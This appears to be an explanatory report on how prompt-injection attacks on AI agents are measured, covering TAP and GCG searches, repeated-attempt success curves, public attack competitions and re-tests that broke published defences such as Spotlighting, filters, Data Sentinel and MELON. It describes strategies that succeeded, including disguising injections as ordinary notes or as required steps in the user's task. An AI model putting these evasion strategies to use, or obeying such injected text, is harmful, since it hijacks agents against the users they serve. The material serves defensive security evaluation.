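The best TAP attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded 45.2% of the time and the best GCG attack 24.1%, although GCG had access to the model's weights and TAP did not. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours for a single-task search compared with 1.5 for GCG, and 2.4 hours for a universal search compared with 21.9 for GCG.

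An attacker with access to the model's weights could also have run TAP, so that access did not make the attacker weaker. GCG's measured success rate was lower because its search used the weights poorly. When a paper reports that a defence withstood a white-box attack, readers still need to know how effective the search was.

The table doesn't show that black-box attacks are better in general. GCG could change only 30 tokens around a fixed instruction, while TAP could write hundreds of characters of persuasive prose. TAP's advantage also depended on which model wrote the prose. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, universal TAP did worse than universal GCG. GCG can also be stronger when the target only has to produce a particular text, as it was in Jia and colleagues' tests of StruQ.

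Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker model improved single-task TAP on Qwen3-4B by a factor of 1.2 and universal TAP by a factor of 4.2. Writing one text that works across many tasks seems to demand much more of the attacker model. An evaluator who uses a small attacker model to save money may therefore get a low ASR that is weak evidence of the defence's strength.

Which injections work also depends on the target model. Qwen3-4B often obeyed injections written as authoritative orders to drop its task. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders, and the injections that worked on it looked like ordinary document content or a necessary step in the user's task. GPT-5 also tended to ask for clarification before acting, which stopped many attacks. Gemma3-4B was more resistant than Qwen3-4B, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because it couldn't carry them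 out.

### Two figures for GPT-5

Universal TAP had an ASR of 4.7% on GPT-5, but Hofer and colleagues also report that it succeeded on 30% of the test cases over four attempts. These figures seem incompatible. Four independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed at least once about 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95^4). Without independence, four attempts at 4.7% could still break at most 18.8% of the cases, even if their successes never overlapped.

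Each of the four attempts was a complete search, and the researchers ran the resulting injection six times, so every test case had 24 runs. The ASR is the share of all runs that succeeded. The 30% figure appears to be the share of test cases in which at least one of the 24 runs succeeded. The paper doesn't state this rule outright, but counting only one run per search could not give 30%.

The numbers are consistent with this reading. There were 80 × 24 = 1,920 runs, and 4.7% of them is about 90 successes. Thirty per cent is 24 of the 80 cases, so each broken case had on average just under four successes in its 24 runs, and the other 56 cases had none.

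Single-task TAP had almost the same ASR, 4.5%, but broke only about 14% of the cases, or about 11, with roughly eight successes in each. Universal TAP therefore broke more cases but succeeded less reliably in each one. The relevant figure is about 5% for an attacker who gets one chance to plant one injection, and 30% for one who can run four searches and make up to 24 deliveries.

### Transfer between models

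An attacker who can't query the target can search for an injection on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning it also works on the target. To measure transfer for GCG, Hofer and colleagues took 20 test cases on which GCG had succeeded against Qwen3-4B and tried the same injections on seven other models. On Qwen3-4B itself, the single-task injections succeeded 61.3% of the time and the universal ones 47.5%, higher than in the main experiment because the researchers had picked successful injections.

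The injections remained partly effective within the Qwen family. On Qwen3-32B, single-task injections succeeded 24.7% of the time and universal ones 36.0%. On a much larger Qwen model, the rates were 24.4% and 29.6%. Both rates stayed below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 1.9% and 7.7%. Differences in training and design between families seem to matter more than size. Hofer and colleagues also cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model all failed on the closed models.

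Other injections may transfer better. The experiment used suffixes and prefixes from only one source model, and GCG's strings of odd tokens may exploit quirks of that model. Chen and colleagues report that many of AutoInject's suffixes work on other model families.

A low attack success rate from transferred injections is weak evidence of security. GCG's reused injections succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5, while TAP, which could query GPT-5 during its search, reached 4.7%. The same is true when a developer finds injections on an undefended agent and replays them against the defended one, because the search could not adapt to the defence.

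### What the attacker knows and sees

Knowing the user's request gave TAP no advantage as long as GPT-5 was the attacker, since universal TAP did as well as single-task TAP on both targets. Hofer and colleagues suggest that searching over several tasks keeps the attacker from settling on a pattern that suits only one of them. With Qwen3-4B as the target, the universal injections were only slightly less successful on the travel tasks, which the search had never used. With GPT-5 as the target, they failed completely on those tasks.

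He et al. distinguish adaptive attackers who know how the defence works from those who learn only from failed attempts. Their defence, PIPETTE, retrains an agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Their adaptive searches broke at most 10% of the 40 test cases on the three retrained models they tested this way. These searches learned from the agent's behaviour but had no instructions about PIPETTE. An attacker who wrote injections to satisfy its checks might do better.

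Attacks also differ in the feedback they assume. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, TAP's attacker model received the target's replies and tool calls. AutoInject requires a signal of whether the attack succeeded, and in its main experiments it also received one for whether the agent had completed the user's task. Someone who emails a stranger's agent may get none of this feedback. Chen and colleagues consider the task-completion signal realistic for a developer testing its own agent, or for an attacker who practises on a copy. Extensive feedback is appropriate when searching for weaknesses, but the resulting success rate is a lower bound only for attackers who could get similar feedback.

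### Many successes, few techniques

A search can succeed thousands of times while finding only a few distinct attacks. Reinforcement learning rewards any success, so once an attacker model finds an effective trick, such as convincing the agent that its original task is finished, it can keep earning rewards by repeating that trick with new names and phrasing. He and colleagues call this mode collapse. RL-Hammer and PISmith both reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. He and colleagues report that RL-Hammer's developers saw it satisfy such an incentive by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text.

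He et al. tested whether more successful attacks make better training material for a defence. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B on 560 training cases from AgentDyn. PISmith broke 68.75% of the cases and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. That is about 19 working injections per broken case for PISmith and 23 for RL-Hammer, so many of the injections served the same purpose in the same situation.

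They then retrained the agent on each collection and attacked it with three methods not used in training: a static attack, TAP and genetic search. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tried both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy correct behaviour. The table shows how often the most successful of the three attacks hijacked each agent, with the number of cases out of 40.

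| Retrained agent | Trained on RL-Hammer's injections | Trained on PISmith's injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

In three of the four comparisons, the larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent. He et al. call these rates "worst-case", but each is only the highest of three measured. The rates also don't apply to AgentDojo as a whole, because they chose 40 test cases on which static attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B.

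The evidence for the pattern is weak. Three of the comparisons differ by only one or two cases. The fourth, 19 against 11, is larger, but a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, according to a standard test that treats the two results as independent samples. The experiment shows that a higher count of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it doesn't establish that larger collections are worse.

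He and colleagues also looked for more direct evidence of repetition. They had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and amounts, and reduced these descriptions to 32 basic techniques. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques explained a set of attacks not used in the search. If a search keeps finding new techniques, the rating should rise. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's rating stagnated or fell after the early rounds.

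PIPETTE's own attacker, which earns extra reward for a successful injection that known techniques don't explain, scored about 0.60. Agents trained on its collection of 8,299 injections, the largest, had the lowest attack success rates in all four settings, between 2.5% and 20%. So a large collection can still work well if its injections are varied. The evidence that variety caused the low rates is weaker, because the rating resembles the reward this attacker was trained on, and the collections also differed in size and sampling.

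PIPETTE uses nearly the same reward for new techniques as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers. PIPETTE is a separate paper, not a later version, and doesn't cite the earlier one. A pilot experiment in the earlier paper had mixed results. The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B on static attacks and on RL-Hammer's injections, which clustered around two of AgentDojo's templates. The success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, but the average across unfamiliar static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so even this narrow training helped overall.

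Repetition matters for evaluation as well as training. If a defence blocks the one trick an attacker model keeps using, thousands of failed injections may show only that one technique failed. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the PIPETTE study, recommends asking vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered. That number is more informative than a count of attacks, but it depends on who or what sorts the attacks into techniques, and He and colleagues have not yet checked their language model's ratings against human judgement.

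## How measured success grows with attempts and effort

Universal TAP's success rate against GPT-5 is about 5% per attempt and about 30% over k attempts. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed, which applies to an attacker who gets one chance. The rate over k attempts is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, which applies to an attacker who can keep trying against the same target.

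### From one attempt to k attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 5%, ten attempts give 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Test cases are rarely equally hard, however. If each attempt in case c has its own chance p_c of success, the success rate over k attempts is

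S(k) = the average over c of [ 1 − (1 − p_c)^k ].

Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on 10% of the cases and never on the rest. One attempt per case succeeds 5% of the time. Ten attempts break 99.9% of the vulnerable cases (1 − 0.5^10) and none of the others, so S(10) is about 10%. Applying the simple formula to the 5% average gives 40% (1 − 0.95^10), about four times the correct value.

If attempts are independent, the simple formula can overestimate S(k) but never underestimate it. Each further attempt at a case adds less to the chance of success than the one before, so when successes are concentrated in a few cases, many attempts go to cases where the attack has already succeeded. An evaluator who knows only the average rate can calculate an upper bound on S(k), but not S(k) itself. As k grows, S(k) approaches the share of cases where the attack has any chance of success, which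 is 10% in the example.

A US government evaluation shows the same effect with real attacks. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published it in January 2025. Its testers wrote the new attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. They used a random subset of AgentDojo's workspace tasks to write them, but the attacks also worked in the other three environments.

CAISI then repeated attacks for five attacker tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every case had a 57% chance per attempt, attacks would have succeeded in practically all of them within 25 attempts. The cases where attacks kept failing must have been much harder, since even with a 10% chance per attempt, there is only a 7% chance that all 25 fail. Single-attempt rates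 also varied widely among the tasks. The rate was low for stealing data and high for running a malicious script, and either would do far more damage than a harmless email.

### Attempts that learn from earlier failures

CAISI repeated the same attacks, so the extra successes came from randomness in the model's behaviour. An adaptive attacker's chance of success can also rise from one attempt to the next. Let h_i be the chance that attempt i succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

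1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_k).

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each of its first nine attempts, then works out what the agent responds to and has a 50% chance on the tenth. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 54%, compared with less than 10% for ten independent attempts at 1% each. An attacker that learns can therefore succeed more often than the simple formula for independent attempts predicts.

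Differences between cases have the opposite effect, which can hide the learning. In the earlier example, attacks succeed half the time on 10% of cases. With 1,000 cases, the first attempt breaks 50. The second breaks 25 of the remaining 950, or 2.6%, because half of the easy cases are already broken. An attacker could therefore be getting better at each remaining case while its success rate across those cases stays flat or falls.

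*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compares one round of attack with many. The attacker is a language model that is given the target's earlier responses and can change its approach over 15 rounds. The target has no memory of previous rounds, so the attacker can't gradually weaken its resistance over a long conversation. With the same attackers, targets and 21 scenarios, the attack success rate was 0–1% when only the first round was scored and 8.3–19.0% when all 15 were scored.

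An evaluator who stopped after one round would have missed nearly all of these successes. But the two ranges don't show how many of them came from learning. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time, which is within the higher range. A better comparison would give the attacker 15 separate first attempts with no feedback. An attacker that expects 15 rounds might also use the first to probe the target, so its first-round score would understate what it could do with only one chance.

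Some scenarios were harder to attack than others, and which ones were harder varied by model. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, rates that Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. These two rates are rough, because the published transcripts work out to 15 runs per model in each scenario, but their 95% confidence intervals (36–80% and 1–30%) don't overlap.

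Different attacker models also find different attacks. Pooling three of them produced up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best one alone. Some of that gain may come from making three times as many attempts. An evaluator with a fixed budget would need to test whether three attackers splitting it find more than one attacker using all of it.

### Attempt curves in developers' system cards

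Some developers now publish success rates at several values of k in their system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results from a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes and other developers. Gray Swan ran a competition in which people attacked frontier models across 28 scenarios, trying to make them leak private data or make unintended payments, for example. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models.

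The last column of the table applies the simple formula to each model's rounded single-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 equal, independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | about 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | about 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | about 38% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the measured rate is about half of what the formula gives, so the successes must have been concentrated in some scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers were still ten times as likely to succeed against it as against Opus 5. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9% at 15 attempts. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate of any model not made by Anthropic, 16.5%.

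Nobody revised these attacks after seeing how Opus 5 responded. Anthropic warns that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the rest because that model was a target in the competition, which implies that the others were not. Opus 5 therefore faced a fixed collection of attacks, and the success rate for a fixed collection stops rising once it reaches the share of scenarios where at least one of the attacks can work. Opus 5's 2.0% is a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker with 15 attempts, and one who could learn from each failure might do much better.

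The comparison between developers is also uneven, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would make the other models look more resistant, so they can't explain Anthropic's lead. The lead could still come from differences in how well the collected attacks suit each model.

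Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But results on fixed and adaptive tests can differ. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface.

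Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also shows that similar success rates per attempt can accompany very different patterns. For coding and for computer use, where the agent works through screenshots and mouse clicks, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario. For web browsing, it used attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts per scenario. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and without added safeguards.

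| Environment | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Share expected if all scenarios were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Browsing | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

Attack success rates per attempt are almost the same for coding and computer use. In coding, about 45 successes came from 13 scenarios, or three or four in each. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. A persistent attacker could expect to break a third of the coding scenarios but only one of the computer-use scenarios.

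The coding attacker that Anthropic ran on Opus 5 had trained on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might break more than 13 of them in 200 attempts. Anthropic calls the set-up deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and may be caught if they keep trying. That is a good reason not to treat 13 out of 40 as a forecast of real attacks.

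Safeguards can also affect the two rates differently. When Anthropic added probes, which screen tool outputs for injections, to Opus 4.8 in computer use, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8 out of 14. A difference of one scenario could easily be chance, but these results are not evidence that the probes would stop someone who can try 200 times.

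Attack success rates against older models rose much higher with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. This estimate is close at ten but much too high at a hundred, because the attacks had little or no chance in some of the cases.

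VentureBeat reported similar results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that other developers did not break down their injection results by environment. The comparable figures for their models therefore come mostly from Anthropic's tests, and readers can't check them against the developers' own curves.

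### When few submissions succeed but someone gets through

Public competitions collect far more human attempts than a company's own testers can make. They also show that many attackers can eventually beat a defence even when only a tiny fraction of submissions succeed.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants sent emails to a simulated assistant. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defences and make the assistant send a message with the right contents to the right address. Participants knew how each defence worked, though not every detail of the set-up. They could not see the assistant's answer, but they learned which of these steps each email had completed, and they were not penalised for failed attempts.

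The main phase received about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of the emails, and about 180,000 of those escaped detection. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails triggered the email tool, and about 3,000, or 0.8% of all submissions, got both the address and the contents right.

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that this percentage reflects both how hard a defence is to break and how much effort people put into breaking it. A team may submit hundreds of failed drafts against one defence, then reuse its successful email against others. The researchers therefore also calculate a team success rate, the share of teams attempting a challenge that eventually solved it. The rates below are for the most complex task, in which the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also had to leak a figure from another email.

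| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker, which reads the model's activations | 44.0% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% |
| All of these together | 16.6% |

Even with every defence running, one team in six got past them. This rate depends on which teams take part and how long they keep trying. But it counts each team only once, so a thousand failed attempts by one team can't make a defence look stronger.

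Two defences with the same team success rate could still take very different amounts of work to beat. Teams that beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. The average was 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. These averages leave out every team that gave up, so they understate the effort an ordinary team would need. The number of submissions also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 426 for the text classifier, almost five times the average. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average, so teams, tasks or both must have differed greatly.

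The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, in which no submission got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is better evidence than a zero success rate from fixed attack templates, because knowledgeable people were trying to win prizes. But it covers only those participants' attempts over about five weeks, and the organisers had changed so many things at once that they couldn't say which change mattered most.

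*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Participants saw the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, but not which model they were attacking. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it also left no sign in the agent's final answer. This is a stricter test than the attack success rate used elsewhere, because an agent could carry out the attacker's task and still reveal the attack.

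Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and participants broke it in all 37. Gemini's success rate per attempt was 17 times that of Opus, but its share of scenarios broken was less than three times as high, partly because that share can't exceed 100%.

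The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated over all attempts or only those submitted for judging. Any message to the agent counted as an attempt here, and participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt. They submitted about 68,000, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 0.8% from LLMail-Inject, where participants submitted their emails without seeing the assistant's answer.

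Dziemian and colleagues found that each model's total number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The growth didn't slow, so further attempts would probably have produced more successes. But the total counts every different successful attack, including many against the same scenario, so it can keep rising even if no new scenario is breached. For some models, successes per attempt rose for a while, possibly because someone found an effective approach and others reused it.

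They describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more than most real attackers do. That extra knowledge makes the rates a poor estimate of what happens in deployment, but an attacker with the same knowledge could still exceed them. Many of the attempts were drafts or came from inexperienced people, so a more skilled attacker could succeed more often on every measure.

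### Which budget suits which attacker

Someone who posts one injection on a public web page may reach thousands of agents without targeting any one of them. The success rate per attempt is a suitable measure of this attack, because the expected number of hijacked agents is the number that read the page multiplied by the average success rate. At an average rate of 0.2%, an injection read by 10,000 agents would hijack about 20 of them. This holds even if the agents differ greatly in how easy they are to hijack, as long as the test cases resemble the agents' tasks.

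An attacker who wants one particular company's data can email that company's assistant repeatedly, so the relevant success rate is the chance that at least one of k attempts works. A suitable k depends on how many emails the attacker can send before somebody notices. It might be 5 or 15 for a closely watched system, and hundreds for one that processes messages with no human review.

Other attackers can practise in private and deliver only the injection that works best. An evaluation should give them separate budgets for practice attempts and deliveries. If an attacker makes 1,000 practice attempts on a copy of the agent and then sends one email, the evaluation should measure how often that final injection works in new runs. The average over all the practice attempts would understate the attacker's chances.

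Attackers can practise most easily on an open model, but anyone can also rent a commercial model and build a copy of the target around it. The copy need not be exact. CAISI's testers wrote their attacks for one office environment, and those attacks still worked in the other three. Developers who assume that outsiders can't practise without knowing the system's details may therefore test with too small a search budget.

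A defence that only slows attackers down can still be useful because it makes them work harder. Raising the average from 89 submissions to 506 might discourage a person writing emails by hand. It would make little difference to an attacker whose program can submit thousands of variants overnight, unless the operator limits the program's attempts or bans its account.

A single success rate can't describe the risk from all these attackers, and even the ranking of two defences can change with the number of attempts. Suppose defence A leaves 10% of cases open to an attack that works half the time on each attempt, while defence B leaves every case open to one that works 2% of the time. With one attempt, the success rates are 5% for A and 2% for B. With ten, they are about 10% and 18%, and with fifty they are 10% and 64%. B is safer only if the attacker gets few attempts, and publishing only the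 single-attempt rates would hide this.

Developers can also use the shape of the curve to work out what to fix. A's curve flattens early because its failures come from a few cases, so a developer could look for what those cases have in common. B's curve keeps rising because every case has a small weakness, so limiting the number of attempts would help B much more.

A flat curve shows only that the attacks in the test have stopped succeeding on new cases. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and broke one. More attempts of the same kind might add little, but an attacker with a new technique could still break some of the other 13.

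## Published defences re-tested with stronger attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that they had got past twelve published defences. They used familiar kinds of attack, but adapted them to each defence and gave them more computation. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and their paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

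### How the re-test worked

Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, and automated attacks succeeded against each at least 96% of the time.

For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. They consider gradient search unreliable for language models and used it only on RPO. Against StruQ and Data Sentinel they used reinforcement learning, with an attacker model that read the methodology section of the defence's paper and proposed an injection. The attacker model then received a score based on the target's output probabilities and revised its proposal over five rounds.

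They ran a search against the other eight defences, using 80 AgentDojo test cases from the Slack, travel and workspace environments. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new injections after reading earlier ones, the agent's responses to them and a critic model's ratings. The search could query the agent up to 800 times per case. It didn't need the agent's weights or output probabilities, but when the defence was a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score.

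In the human competition, more than 500 people attacked AgentDojo agents for a share of $20,000 in prizes. They could see the user's task, the attacker's task, and the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organisers hid the model's name and didn't say whether a defence was running. They awarded more points for shorter injections to encourage new approaches.

In one run against StruQ, the attacker could choose the phrase that the model had to print. It learned to repeat a string many times, which makes almost any language model likely to echo it. The researchers had to check successful attacks by hand because an attack like this can score highly without testing StruQ's defence.

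A case counts as broken in the search if any injection works within the 800 queries, while the static test uses one fixed template. Part of the difference between the two rates could therefore come from extra attempts. But the search rarely needed many attempts, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, the median number of queries before the first success was 13.

The table gives the AgentDojo results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, and GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

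| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini | Static attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
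| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static template never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. An evaluator who used the template to test any of these defences on that model would have measured an ASR of 0% that was not due to the defence.

### Prompting defences

Spotlighting marks untrusted text with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool output. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while a search-based attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

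Spotlighting's 1% static rate was measured on MetaSecAlign 70B, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the static rate on that model was 5%. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%, so even the weak test gave little evidence that it worked there. The search succeeded in 99% of cases against Spotlighting on Gemini, MetaSecAlign and Llama-3.3 70B, and in 95% to 100% of cases against Prompt Sandwiching on the same models.

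Both defences assume that an injection works by drawing the model's attention away from the user's request. Many successful injections instead presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Reminding the agent of the user's request doesn't help against these injections and may give the agent a reason to follow them.

GPT-5 Mini is an exception. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on it from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would normally produce in 80 cases. Spotlighting may have made this model more secure, or it may only have made good injections harder for this search to find. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would produce a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

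### Defences trained into the model

StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune a model to ignore injections. Both rely on the training examples being varied enough for the model to resist attacks it has never seen.

The hand-written attack in Jia and colleagues' tests almost never worked against StruQ. Nasr and colleagues' attacker, which could add text before the data, made the model print a fixed phrase in every case they tried, usually by imitating a system-level message. StruQ's training had evidently not taught the model to judge a message by its position rather than its style.

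MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search succeeded in 96% of cases. The training still slowed the attacker, since the median number of queries before the first success was 37, compared with 14 for Llama-3.3 70B, the model MetaSecAlign is based on. The extra queries would hinder someone sending emails by hand, but a program can easily make 37.

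### Filters

Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers that their developers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial Google service whose design is not public. On Gemini, the search succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard and in at least 90% against each of the other three.

A filter of this kind relies on injections looking suspicious when read on their own. The search found injections that resembled ordinary office notes, such as a reminder about a company policy. Whether a note like that is malicious depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, and the filter has neither piece of information. A stricter filter would block more legitimate notes.

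PIGuard had a lower attack success rate, but Gemini completed only 39% of user tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues say it's unclear whether the filter would keep its extra resistance if it were tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

### Checks that depend on a secret

Data Sentinel gives a separate detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. An injection in that text should stop the detector from repeating the key. The developers tested it with some adaptive attacks, including GCG, and reported that it missed almost none.

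Nasr and colleagues tested Data Sentinel, which assumes that any text able to redirect the target model will also distract the detector. They asked the target to do one of two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text or deciding whether it was spam, and trained an attacker to make it do the other. The target reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task, about the same as with no defence, and the detector missed the attack every time. The successful text redefined the terms of the user's task and never told the target to abandon it. This redirected the target without distracting the detector.

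MELON, described in its paper as a "provable defense", runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs from the first run. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool outputs rather than the user, so MELON flags an injection.

MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise, and assumes that an injection will have the same effect both times. On Llama-3.3 70B with MELON, the static template succeeded 23% of the time. The search reached 76% with no information about MELON, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. When the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's design and code, it soon broke the assumption with injections that told the agent to behave differently if its task was to summarise, and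 the rate rose to 95%. Most of the increase came from better search, before the attacker knew anything about the design.

### People against the automated search

The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios compared, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. Each scenario combined a pair of AgentDojo tasks with a model and a defence. The search ran once per scenario, with up to 800 queries, whereas up to about 500 people attacked each scenario.

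The gap is smaller when the search is compared with individual participants. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would do considerably better if it were run several times, because its results varied a lot between runs.

The share of human submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking, it fell from 11.1% without MELON to 0.4% with it. But on five of the six models, the share was higher with PromptGuard than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the filter and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, so the increase probably reflects differences in who attacked, how hard they tried and what they had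 already learned.

### Why the results do not rank the defences

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences. They tested each defence the way its original paper did, so the 80% for Data Sentinel is an accuracy on a text task, while the 96% for MetaSecAlign is the share of agents that were hijacked. Even on AgentDojo, they excluded some attacker tasks for Protect AI because the filter had deleted the secret the attacker was supposed to steal.

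The defences in the table mostly faced the same search on the same cases, but their attack success rates are still only lower bounds. The ranking of the defences also changes with the model. Attacks succeeded much less often against PIGuard than against Spotlighting on Gemini (71% against 99%), but slightly more often on GPT-5 Mini (49% against 47%).

*AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, treats a comparison as meaningless if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. It therefore gives every defence the same attack text and leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns. But the same text may be close to the worst case for one defence and far from it for another.

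The researchers chose the twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, not at random. They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before reading untrusted data, because attacks on them would be guaranteed to fail in most of the selected cases. The results therefore mainly concern defences that rely on a model or classifier to resist or recognise an injection.

### Eight defences on small models

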